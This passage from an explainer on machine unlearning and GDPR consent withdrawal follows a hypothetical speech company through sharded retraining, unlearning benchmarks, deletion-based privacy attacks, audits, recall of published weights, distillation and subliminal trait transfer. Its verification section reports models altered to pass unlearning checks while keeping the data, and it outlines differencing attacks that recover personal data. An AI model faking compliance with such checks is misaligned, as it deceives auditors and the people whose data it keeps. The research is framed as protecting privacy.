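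Usually nobody has checked whether a model has retained one ordinary person's records. The speech company could prompt its model repeatedly and compare the results with the woman's 200 files, and it could ask people who know her whether a generated clip sounds like her. If no recording comes back but her friends recognise the voice every time, the model has memorised nothing in Cooper and Grimmelmann's sense, and a copyright court following the Munich ruling would probably find no copy of her recordings. Under the EDPB's test, though, the company would have trouble calling the model anonymous if anyone could generate her voice without great effort.

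Suppose instead that the model reproduces one recording once in every 200 attempts to extract it. A regulator might call that risk insignificant if the model runs on the company's own servers and each customer's use is limited. That judgment would be hard to defend for the weights the company published, because each attempt costs a fraction of a cent. The EDPB has not said what probability counts as insignificant.

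## Can one person's data be removed from a trained model?

A company can always remove one person's data from a model by deleting the model and training a new one without that data. *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report Shrishak wrote for the EDPB in March 2024, describes this as an effective way to implement the right to erasure, but a very expensive one for large models. It would cost the speech company €500,000 each time. Since 2015, researchers have looked for cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning. For small, simple models, they have methods that are proven to work. For large language models, the methods they have tested tend to leave traces of the data, damage the model's other abilities, or both.

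### What counts as removal

The company can't check its work by training a model without the woman's recordings and seeing whether the weights match, because training involves chance. The software starts from random weights and shuffles the recordings into random batches, so two runs on identical data produce two different models. Researchers therefore compare all the models that removal and retraining could each produce, and how likely each model is.

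Let D be the whole dataset, U the data to remove, and A the training procedure. Training without U gives the model A(D∖U), which depends partly on chance. An unlearning procedure B starts from the finished model and U, and produces a changed model B(A(D), U). Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[B(A(D), U) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D∖U) ∈ S].

In words, any property that a model might have, such as giving one of the woman's sentences an unusually high probability, is exactly as likely after unlearning as after retraining without her. Certified unlearning allows a small gap, which two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), limit:

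Pr[B(A(D), U) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖U) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two procedures swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε and δ. Suppose a model retrained without the woman's data would have a 1% chance of showing some telltale property. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the unlearned model's chance is at most about 1.11%. With ε = 5, the limit is 148%, which rules out nothing. If a company advertises certified unlearning without giving its ε, readers can't tell how strong the guarantee is.

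Most methods for large models are approximate and come with no such limit. The developer changes the model, runs some tests, and reports how it behaves. In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2026), Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez think that this falls short of what the right to be forgotten requires.

### Training in shards

The best-known exact method that avoids full retraining is SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The company has to adopt it before it trains the model. Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, describes four steps, shown here for a company with one million examples:

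1. **Sharding.** The company divides the examples into 20 separate groups, or shards, of 50,000.
2. **Isolation.** It trains 20 separate models, each on one shard.
3. **Slicing.** It splits each shard into, say, ten slices of 5,000 and adds them to the training one at a time, saving a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. **Aggregation.** The 20 models answer every query together, for example by majority vote.

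If someone withdraws one example, the company retrains only the model for the shard that contained it, on 50,000 examples instead of a million. If the example was in the eighth slice, the company can start from the copy it saved after the seventh. The other 19 models never used the example, so they don't need to change.

The saving shrinks quickly as requests add up. Each withdrawal has a 95% chance of missing any given shard, so the chance that 50 scattered withdrawals all miss it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The company should therefore expect to retrain 18 or 19 of its 20 shards. If it scattered the woman's 200 recordings at random, they alone would almost certainly affect every shard, so it would have to keep each speaker's recordings together in one shard.

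Suppose a company splits its training data into 20 equal shards and trains a separate model on each. If the cost of training is proportional to the amount of data and a full retraining costs €500,000, retraining one shard's model costs €25,000. If 50 speakers withdraw in a year and the company handles each request separately, it pays €1.25 million, compared with €25 million for 50 full retrainings. If it handles all the requests together at the end of the year, it has to retrain 92% of the shards on average, which costs about €460,000, little less than a full retraining. Sharding therefore helps most when the company must act on each request promptly. Shrishak suggests grouping the people who are most likely to ask for deletion, which would help if the company could guess who they are.

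Sharding may also reduce accuracy, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues note, because each model learns from only 5% of the data. The company must store up to 200 saved copies of the weights and run 20 models for every query. Voting works well for a model that chooses between labels, such as "benign" and "malignant", but a model that writes text or generates speech would have to combine 20 sets of probabilities at every step.

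### Estimating what the data changed

Influence-based methods estimate how far the deleted data moved the model's weights, then reverse that change. They are exact for a very simple model. Suppose a model consists of one number, its estimate of how long a recording lasts, and the company has trained it on recordings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 seconds. Training finds the number with the smallest total squared error, which is the average, 4 seconds.

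At that number, the slopes of the five errors add up to zero, because otherwise a small change to the number would reduce the total error. The company now wants to remove the 10-second recording, whose error has a slope of 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. The total error on the other four recordings has a curvature (the rate at which its slope changes) of 2 × 4 = 8. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives −1.5, and adding that to 4 gives 2.5, exactly the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

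For a model with many weights w, the same step is

w_new = w + H⁻¹g,

where g is the slope of the error on the deleted data and H is a table of the curvature of the error on the remaining data, for every pair of weights. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, show that a random sample of the remaining data can stand in for all of it when calculating H. They designed their method to correct models trained on bad data, so they do not require that every trace of the deleted data disappear.

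The method assumes that training reached the lowest possible error, but engineers usually stop training large neural networks sooner. It works best when the error surface is convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but a neural network's error surface has many low points. For a model with eight billion weights, the table H would have 64 billion billion entries, so engineers have to approximate it.

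Many certified methods add random noise to the weights to hide whatever the estimate missed. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues find that this noise can noticeably reduce accuracy as models grow. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, report that most of the theory covers convex problems with few weights relative to the amount of data, and they consider the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods poorly understood outside those conditions.

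### Pushing a language model away from the data

The usual methods for language models are cruder. Each training step moves the weights from w to w − η·g. Gradient ascent instead moves them to w + η·g, with g computed on the text to be removed, so that the error on that text rises. It starts from the final weights, so it does not run the training backwards. The method relies on the assumption that raising the error on a passage removes what the model learned from it.

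Gradient ascent also has no natural place to stop. The error on a passage can go on rising without limit, and a model that produces only gibberish has a very high error on the passage. Developers have tried several ways round this:

- GradDiff raises the error on the deleted text while lowering it on a sample of the rest.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the deleted text as an answer to avoid, with a limit on how hard it pushes.
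- Representation editing changes the model's intermediate calculations on the deleted text rather than its final output.

GradDiff assumes that the sample covers every ability worth keeping, and the model may get worse at anything the sample leaves out. *Nullify* (2026) calls all methods that change the weights in this way inherently destructive, because the same weights are used for both the text to be removed and everything else. Grasshoff and colleagues report that performance may deteriorate exponentially as developers remove more data.

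Gradient ascent can reveal the data it is meant to remove if it goes too far. A model that has never seen somebody's phone number should give each possible next digit a probability of about 10%. If gradient ascent pushes the correct digit down to 0.01%, anyone who can see the probabilities will notice that one digit is oddly unlikely, and can guess that it is the correct one.

### What tests on language models show

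To test an unlearning method properly, researchers compare the unlearned model with one trained without the deleted data. Several benchmarks supply that second model. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes one of them, TOFU (2024), in which researchers train a model further on questions and answers about invented authors, then try to remove what it learned about some of them. Because the authors don't exist, nothing else in the training data mentions them. Another benchmark, MUSE, uses news articles and books.

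Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh compared eleven methods on both benchmarks in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (November 2026), using models with one to eight billion weights. They gave each method four tests. The table counts the results for removing a tenth of TOFU's authors.

| Test | Passed | Partly passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model performs badly on the removed data | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| The model still performs well on the remaining data | 1 | 0 | 10 |
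| An outsider cannot tell from the answers what the developer removed | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The developer can show a difference between removed and remaining data | 8 | 0 | 3 |

No method passed all four tests. The only one that kept its performance on the remaining data failed the test against outsiders. However, removing a tenth of a dataset is a demanding case, and the woman's recordings are 0.02% of the company's. Removing one person's data may do far less damage, although a company that did this for each person who withdrew consent, one after another, would eventually face the same problem.

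Tiwary and colleagues then improved the results with their own method. The original model drafts each answer, and the software rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability than the original does. Performance on the remaining data improved for nine of the eleven methods, though it still fell short of a retrained model's. But the original model, with the data still in it, remains in use, so this is closer to output suppression than to removal.

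Unlearning may be easier in TOFU than in real life, since the model sees the invented authors only in a short extra round of training at the end. *Hubble* (2025) comes closer to an ordinary model. Its developers trained models with up to eight billion weights from scratch, and inserted biographies, book passages and other texts into the training data at random, some once and some up to 256 times. They tried three unlearning methods on an eight-billion-weight model, and none met the target set by the retrained model.

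### Removed data that comes back

An unlearning method can pass its developer's tests and fail later. Companies often compress a model before releasing it, storing each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Unlearning typically changes each weight by a tiny amount, and compression can round the change away. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which up to 83% of the supposedly removed knowledge returned after compression. In the 2026 paper's own tests, some of the removed knowledge returned for every gradient-based method.

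Compression does not always have this effect. In *DurableUn* (2026), Khan and Sohel tested seven methods on a Llama 3 model and found that mild compression did no harm, while heavy compression brought removed content back. With the best methods, less of it returns. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), heavy compression raised the score for verbatim recall of removed news articles from about 1 to 6 out of 100, and the score for knowledge of their contents from about 19 to 29. For removed books, both scores fell slightly. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports forgetting that survives compression substantially better. A developer who knows that customers will compress a model can therefore plan for it, and should also test the compressed version.

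Further training can also undo the removal, even if the new data is unrelated to the removed data. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) found that when image recognition models learned new tasks, they tended to regain abilities that conventional unlearning methods had removed. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the same problem in image generators. If the speech company unlearned the woman's recordings and a call centre then trained the model further on its own calls, some of her voice could return without anybody intending it.

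Rounding a model's weights or training it on something else can bring back data that was supposed to have been removed. This is good evidence that many approximate removal methods hide data rather than remove it.

### Perfect retraining can expose other people

Even if retraining were free, exact unlearning could still reveal the deleted data to someone who compares the model before and after the deletion. Suppose a firm publishes the total of its employees' salaries as €500,000, and Alice asks it to delete hers. The new total is €440,000, so anyone can work out that Alice earned €60,000. The same kind of comparison can work on trained models, and Grasshoff and colleagues describe attacks that recovered removed training data with high confidence. The speech company has already published its weights, so anyone could compare the old version with a new one trained without the woman's data.

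She could reasonably accept that risk for herself. In February 2026, *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues) showed that a deletion can also expose people who never asked to be deleted. Its simplest example uses a median, the middle value of a list. Five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand euros, and the firm publishes the median, 40. The person who earns 60 then withdraws. With four people left, the firm publishes the lower of the two middle values, 30, which reveals the salary of someone who stayed.

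Grouping people by similarity can reveal personal data in the same way. Suppose a program divides customers into two groups and publishes the average age in each. The younger group has four people with an average age of 25, so their ages add up to 100. After someone in the older group withdraws, the boundary shifts and one person moves from the younger group to the older one. The younger group now has three people with an average age of 20, for a total of 60, so the person who moved must be 40. Cohen and colleagues ran simulations in which an attacker also worked out the group sizes, then identified individual values exactly.

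One could object that a median reveals somebody's salary even without deletions. Their main theorem answers this with a task that a company can perform once while protecting everyone. It works as follows:

1. The dataset contains ordinary people's records, plus some blank records that belong to the attacker.
2. The company must answer one batch of counting questions about the ordinary records, and the number of blanks determines which batch.
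3. The company adds noise to its answers, which protects everyone as long as it answers only one batch.
4. The attacker asks the company to delete some blanks. A model retrained perfectly without them has to answer the next batch.
5. After enough deletions, the attacker has noisy answers to all the questions, and can combine them to reconstruct almost every record.

Suppose there are a million questions in ten batches, and deleting 15 blanks moves the company on to the next batch. An attacker with 150 blanks could then go through all ten batches and reconstruct a dataset of 500,000 people. These figures are only illustrative. The theorem shows that, as datasets grow, the number of records the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly.

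Cohen and colleagues built this task to make the attack work, and nobody would design a speech model that way. Their result shows that a company can meet the standard definition of perfect unlearning exactly and still harm the people who stayed by leaking their data. It does not show that retraining a real model leaks its dataset. They propose a further condition, that the updated outputs must reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what an observer could work out from the first output and the deleted records. A firm could satisfy it by publishing total salaries with a little noise added, then subtracting the exact salary of anyone who leaves.

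This gives the speech company another reason to process withdrawals in batches. If it retrains once a year to remove 50 people's data, it releases one new model instead of 50, and any differences an attacker finds between the old and new models combine the effects of all 50 removals.

### Why outsiders cannot easily check

The woman cannot see inside the company's model, and she has no copy of the model it would have trained without her data. She can only query the model and judge its answers. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested how far such checks can be trusted, using image and face recognition models. They changed the models' outputs but not the internal calculations that recognised the images, and the models passed the checks in about 97% of trials.

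The standard tests have another weakness, even when the company is honest. Researchers often run a membership inference test and count a result no better than guessing as success. Shrishak objects that a well-made model may already resist the test before any data is removed. Passing it afterwards would then not show that the company had removed the woman's recordings.

A checker with access to the weights still cannot prove whether the company used her recordings, because developers can arrive at similar weights from different training data. Exact unlearning is defined by the procedure, so a checker ideally needs evidence of what the company did.

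There are several ways to get better evidence, but each requires the company's cooperation:

- An auditor could compare the internal calculations of the original and changed models on the deleted data. Zhou and colleagues' version of this was right in about 99% of cases when a developer claimed to have removed a whole category and 95% for individual items. The auditor needs to run both models, and must trust that the company submitted the ones it really uses.
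- The developer could measure how differently the two models treat the deleted data, as Tiwary and colleagues propose. This is evidence that the developer produces about its own work.
- The developer could supply a cryptographic proof that it carried out the right calculation, without revealing anybody's data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) warns that a dishonest developer could choose the order of the training data so as to forge an update, and designs its proofs to resist this.

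*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of these methods, treats verification as the basis for holding developers accountable, but Grasshoff and colleagues find that no standard procedure for it exists. For now, a person who asks for removal mostly has to take the company's word that it happened. When the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete its models, it too relied on the company's sworn statement.

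### Deleting the files too early

If the speech company deletes the woman's 200 files as soon as she asks, it may no longer be able to remove her data from the model. Gradient ascent and influence updates both need the deleted data, because they calculate the slope of the model's error on it. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) summarizes the problem as "we cannot unlearn from nothing". But each extra day the company keeps the files adds to her risk, and she has told it to stop using them.

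A company that has deleted everybody else's data may also be unable to work out what its model would have been without one person's. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies this case, in which the company has only the model and the records to remove. Suppose two hospitals each train a model that finds the lowest temperature at which a patient turned out to have an infection. One has infected patients at 38.2, 38.5 and 39.0 degrees, and the other at 38.2, 39.4 and 40.0, so both models consist of the single number 38.2. If the patient at 38.2 withdraws, the correct new number is 38.5 for the first hospital and 39.4 for the second. Nobody can tell which from the old model and the withdrawn record, because they are identical in the two hospitals.

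Radić and colleagues prove that the same difficulty arises for several standard learning methods. Training may discard exactly the information needed for a later deletion, so a model can support deletions only if it stores more about its training data. For simple threshold models like the hospitals', the extra storage grows in proportion to the number of deletions the model must support. In the worst case it amounts to the whole dataset. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) cites a similar proof for exact unlearning with linear classifiers, which are among the simplest models in use.

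The company therefore has to choose between two privacy risks. A thief could steal a million recordings kept for retraining, but if the company deletes them after training, it cannot retrain when someone withdraws. It could instead keep something less sensitive, such as summary information saved during training, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* proposes, though the paper's method still uses the remaining data. For the woman's own files, the sensible order is to block every other use immediately, use them one last time to remove her data from the model or test for it, and then delete them. The company should tell her it is doing this.

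### Limiting each person's influence in advance

Differential privacy avoids much of this by ensuring that no single record can affect the model very much in the first place. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

This is nearly the same formula as for certified unlearning, but the limit applies from the start. If the woman's data had been a single record, the company would already have a model much like one trained without her, and could leave it unchanged when she withdrew.

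In neural networks, developers usually achieve this by capping how far any one example can move the weights at each step, and then adding random noise. The noise reduces accuracy, especially for small groups. For example, a hospital that publishes the number of patients with a disease at ε = 0.1 adds noise that is typically about 10 in size. That is an error of 1% for a count of 1,000, but a third for a rare disease with 30 patients. Similarly, a speech model trained with such noise would probably lose the most accuracy on unusual accents.

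The woman has 200 recordings, however, and the protection weakens as a person's number of records grows. If ε is 0.1 for each recording, it is 200 × 0.1 = 20 for all of hers, and e^20 is about 485 million, so the guarantee gives her no meaningful protection. The company would have to limit each speaker's influence rather than each recording's, which takes more noise. The protection also weakens when many people leave, because a limit on one person's influence is a much looser limit on the influence of 50 people together.

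The influence is also never zero, since a model can't learn from data that has no effect on it. Shrishak therefore describes combining differential privacy with a policy of retiring models. The company deletes each person's files when they withdraw but keeps the model. Once enough people have left, it deletes the model and trains a new one, again with differential privacy. Each new model is another release, though, and the attack that Cohen and colleagues describe works even on a task that a company can perform privately once. To prevent the attack with differential privacy, the company would have to set its noise for all the releases together, which can reduce accuracy much more.

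Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose a compromise that avoids giving customers the noisy model. The developer first trains a model on data altered to protect everyone, then trains it further on the original data and sells the result. When somebody withdraws, the developer goes back to the protected model and repeats only the second round, without that person's data. The method works with many kinds of model and takes much less computation than retraining from scratch. They tested it on four datasets of tables and images, which are far smaller and simpler than the data used to train a large speech or language model.

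Developers can also reduce the problem by changing the order of the training data. In *Hubble*, the finished model had not memorised texts that the developers inserted only in the first quarter of training, while texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than usual. The speech company could put its speakers' recordings early in the run and finish with material that nobody can withdraw. This is not guaranteed to work, but it requires little extra effort.

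### A person's record and what others have recorded

All these definitions concern records. Exact unlearning produces the model that the company would have had without the woman's 200 files, but that model could still contain a great deal about her. Suppose a friend also gave the company 40 recordings of a podcast on which the woman was a guest. If the company removes only her files, the new model will still have learned from her voice on the podcast.

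*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that, in models that predict the properties of materials, removing one record changes the predictions very little if duplicates or closely related records remain, even when the model is retrained from scratch without it. The effect is much stronger for a well-known person. If a thousand newspaper articles give a politician's date of birth, removing the politician's own web page from the training data will not stop a language model from giving it.

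Removing knowledge of a person is therefore a different and larger job. *Unlearning What Matters* recounts that researchers tried in 2023 to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books, and that later analyses found traces of them. A model retrained without the books would meet the standard for removing a record, but it would still have learned about them from reviews, fan sites and quotations. A developer would have to decide what else to remove, and much of that belongs to people who are still willing to let the company use it, such as the journalist who wrote about the politician.

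Withdrawing consent covers only the data the person provided. The woman can withdraw her 200 recordings, but the podcast is partly her friend's, and whether she can have it removed depends on her other rights over her personal data. The result may disappoint her even if the company does everything correctly. If the new model can copy any voice from a short sample, a customer with a clip of her speaking could still generate her voice, even though the model was never trained on her recordings.

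## How far the duty follows copies, later models, synthetic data and outputs

By day 400, the speech company no longer controls everything that came from the woman's recordings. Call centres run the fine-tune, customers have the clips, and strangers have downloaded the weights. The company can delete or change only what it holds. For the rest, the GDPR mostly requires it to tell others that she has withdrawn consent, and each of them must then work out its own obligations to her.

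### Telling others about a withdrawal

According to *Withdrawal of consent*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that erases someone's data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the controller made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased.

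Suppose the woman's form had also let the company share her recordings with a university. Under Article 19, the company would have to tell the university about the erasure, which it could do in one email. If it had put the recordings on a public website, it would also have to make a reasonable effort to reach anyone who had copied them.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, extended these duties in a dispute about telephone directories (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-129/21*, 2022). A subscriber of the Belgian operator Telenet asked Proximus to leave him out of the directories it publishes. Proximus did so, but Telenet then sent a routine update that did not mark his details as confidential, and Proximus's software put him back in. The Belgian regulator fined Proximus €20,000.

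The court held that Proximus had to pass on the withdrawal to the operator that had supplied the data and to the directories Proximus had sent it to. It also had to take reasonable steps to inform search engines. Where several companies rely on the same consent, the person can withdraw it by contacting any one of them. The companies that receive the notice must tell those they sent the data to, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch.

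Deleted data could return to the speech company in the same way if it restored an old backup or downloaded a shared dataset again, so it needs to check its list of withdrawn accounts after every restore. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 European authorities questioned 764 controllers about erasure. Backups were one of seven recurring problems, and another was that some controllers anonymised data badly instead of deleting it.

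A recipient that is notified does not always have to erase anything. If the university relied on the woman's consent, it lost its permission when she wrote to the company. If it had its own legal ground, such as a task in the public interest, it could keep the recordings unless she objected, and perhaps even then. She can ask the company who the recipients are. The CNIL notes that a 2023 EU court ruling entitles people to the recipients' names, though a company that published the data openly may be able to give only general categories.

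Both articles concern personal data, so whether they cover the fine-tune again depends on what the model contains. The call centres that received it are recipients of her data only if the weights hold one of her recordings. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB wrote that Article 19 may require a developer to notify a company that deploys its model, though it was discussing models trained unlawfully. In practice, the speech company may as well tell all 40 call centres, since it could email them in an afternoon and testing the model for her recordings would take much longer.

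A company can do all this only if it knows who has the data. In 2024 the CNIL recommended that developers who share datasets log downloads, or give access through an interface that records who took what. It also suggested a licence clause requiring re-users to pass on any erasure, similar to the contract terms it favours for moving customers to updated models. These measures don't help with data that has already been shared, because a company can't log past downloads.

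### What happened when researchers withdrew image datasets

The best evidence on recall comes from two datasets: MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft dataset for face recognition, and DukeMTMC, which contained video of people on the Duke University campus. Their creators took them offline in April 2019 after critics objected to how the pictures had been collected. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, looked for what remained of both datasets.

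| What remained | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still on two public archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with the original images | 5 | 2 |
| Online repositories with models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

Scaling up the sample figures in the last row gives estimates of about 270 and 365 uses in a single year after the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because they had no systematic way to find every derivative and mostly did not look outside published research.

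The creators did little to discourage this. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". One of the Duke researchers apologised publicly for breaking the university's ethics rules, but not on the dataset's page. Both websites stopped working, so the official copies of the licences were no longer available there. A student who found a copy of the dataset in 2020 could easily have been unaware that anything was wrong.

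The licences had not worked well even before that. MS-Celeb-1M was licensed for non-commercial research only, but just 3 of the 21 repositories with models trained on it repeated that restriction. One commenter on a discussion site wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences do not apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

The LAION-5B image collection went offline in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse images in it. By then, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen had all been trained on parts of it. When someone found their own medical records in the collection, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, because LAION only listed links. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) reports that the developers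 of PLIP, a medical image model, used 32,000 LAION-5B images without filtering them rigorously. The paper proposes recording every model's sources so that people can find the affected models when a dataset turns out to be bad.

Retracted papers show how easily a notice gets separated from what it is about. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that peS2o, a public collection of papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. The text of 79% of them does not mention the retraction. When Gracia gave five models corrected and uncorrected versions of official texts side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each version was dated and the correction was labeled, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

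A wrong number in a paper and a person's withdrawal are different problems, but in both cases a notice works much better when it is attached to the data. An email to a researcher who left two years ago achieves nothing, whereas if the university's copy of the woman's recordings carries an identifier for each speaker, software can act on a list of withdrawn identifiers.

### Published weights

The company cannot recall the weights it published, and people may already have built other models from them. Hugging Face hosted 3,265,679 models by 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), and many of them are modified versions of others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of the site's model downloads are of models at least two modifications away from the original.

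A licence clause requiring people to replace old versions would help only if it were kept each time someone modified the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to become more permissive as people modify models. Developers' descriptions of their models also get shorter and rely more on templates. If re-users kept an erasure clause as rarely as they kept Microsoft's restriction, one model in seven would have it after one round of modification and about one in 50 after two.

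The company can still do several useful things:

- It can remove the old file but leave the page up, with a notice that a newer version replaces it and why.
- It can email anyone who gave an address to download the file.
- It can ask the hosting site to take down copies, and ask developers of known fine-tunes to switch to the new version.

The notice should identify the version and leave out the woman's name. Naming her would tell strangers who still have the old weights whose recordings to look for in them.

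Unlabelled descendants are harder to find. *Spanner* proposes a way to estimate how closely two language models are related from their weights alone, and cites a growing number of similar methods. If these methods also work on speech models, the company could use them to search public sites for unlabelled descendants of its own model. A match would show that a model is related to the old one, but not that it still contains the woman's recordings. The search would also miss copies on private computers.

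Once a company has published a model's weights, its duty is mostly to notify, and it can meet that duty without recovering any copies. The more important decision is whether to publish the weights at all. The CNIL recommended access through an interface for the riskiest cases, and a model that can imitate the people whose data it was trained on is a good candidate. A company that serves such a model from its own computers can replace it for everyone in a day.

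### Fine-tunes

The company made the call-centre fine-tune itself, so it has the same duty to the woman for it as for the original model. If it retrains the original without her recordings on day 730, the fine-tune is still based on the old weights, so the company then has to repeat the extra training on the new ones. This usually costs less than retraining the original, provided that the company kept the call-centre data.

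If a customer did the extra training, the company can't repeat it because it doesn't have the customer's data. It can only supply the new weights and ask the customer to switch to them. The customer's own data is a reason to delay the switch but not to refuse it, since the customer could repeat the training from the new weights.

### Models trained on another model's outputs

A rival that distils the speech model buys thousands of clips generated by the model and trains a smaller model on them, so it never handles the woman's recordings. Her data could still reach the rival's model if a clip repeats one of her recordings or imitates her voice. Experiments on language models suggest that distillation passes on memorised text only to a limited extent.

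Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a large "teacher" on a million web texts. They trained a small "student" on the same texts to match the teacher's probabilities for each word, and a second small model in the ordinary way. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a text and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher did for 0.33% of the texts, the ordinary small model for 0.17%, and the student for 0.07%.

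The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the ordinary small model had not, and the student had memorised 18 of them (0.9%). Since all three models had seen every text, these 18 are the ones the student most plausibly got from the teacher. A student that learned from the teacher's written outputs instead of its probabilities inherited 2.7 times as many. The rival has only finished clips, so it is in that riskier position.

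Other results are less reassuring. Borkar and colleagues cite a 2025 study of translation models in which students typically did inherit what their teachers had memorised. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students retained part of the private text that their teachers had memorised. For 11.35% of the samples, a student retained exactly as many tokens as its teacher, though this may include samples of which both had retained very little. *From Teacher to Student* (2025) recommends distillation for privacy-sensitive uses. That seems reasonable for reducing leaks, but distillation is a weak way to honour a withdrawal, because the student may still keep some of the data and nobody knows whose.

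#### Traits that pass on unseen

Models can also pass on traits through data that has no visible connection to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026, first released in 2025). They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the plain numbers and trained a second copy of the model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

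This worked only when the two models had the same starting point or closely matched ones. A simple model shows why. Suppose a model with weights w answers an input x with w·x, which means multiplying each weight by the matching part of x and adding up the results. Teacher and student both start at w₀. The teacher learns something that moves its weights to w₀ + d. The student then trains on the teacher's answer to an unrelated input x. With constant factors folded into the step size η, one training step moves the student by

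η(d·x)x.

The overlap between this move and the teacher's own move d is

η(d·x)².

A square is never negative, so the student moves towards what the teacher learned, or at worst sideways, although x had nothing to do with it. If the student starts from different weights v₀, the overlap becomes

η(d·x)(d·x + (w₀ − v₀)·x),

which can be negative, because the student is now mostly learning to make up for the different starting point. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of the first kind for neural networks in general, for a single small step.

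Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new weights, and not when they adjusted all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model said "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the opening instructions it had seen in training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

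Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report contrary results on both the method and the shared start. They got the effect when adjusting all the weights of a small model, and a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical gain among those 97% was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Part of the signal was how often each number appeared.

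For the woman, this matters most where somebody starts from the published weights and trains further on the speech model's clips, because the new model then shares the speech model's starting point, or something close to it. But the researchers deliberately gave their teacher models a strong preference, whereas her 200 recordings changed the speech model very little. The experiments also used text, so they are not direct evidence about voices. Her voice is more likely to spread through a rival who trains on clips in her voice and copies it openly.

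If the rival's distilled model contains her data, the rival is also a controller in its own right, because it decides how to use that model. The speech company probably knows the rival as a customer and can tell it which clips imitate her. The company could also have forbidden customers to train models on its clips, though it would then have to detect violations.

### Synthetic speech

The synthetic speech set contains only generated recordings, but a generated record can still reveal a real person. The generator may have memorised a recording, or it may combine details that fit only one person. If a hospital's artificial patients include a 96-year-old beekeeper with a rare blood disease, and the district has one elderly beekeeper, the neighbours may learn a diagnosis even if the generator copied no single record.

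An output can match a real person by coincidence. In its 2024 draft, the CNIL gave the example of a model trained on anonymous data that writes fiction and happens to give a character a real person's name. It wanted such cases examined one by one. It was stricter about ordinary generative models, treating an output as personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, whether or not it is accurate. By that standard, the woman could complain about a synthetic clip that people recognise as her, even if she never spoke the words.

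A common check compares the synthetic records with two equal-sized groups of real records, one from the training data and one that the developer kept out of training. If the generator learned only general patterns, about half of the synthetic records should have their closest match in each group. If 70% were closest to a training record, that would suggest copying.

This test is poor at protecting individuals. Suppose 100 clips in a synthetic set of 100,000 are copies of real recordings and the rest are clean. The copies all land in the training group, which raises the share from 50% to 50.05%, a smaller change than chance alone produces. The company could publish an excellent test result even if one of the 100 clips is a copy of the woman's recording.

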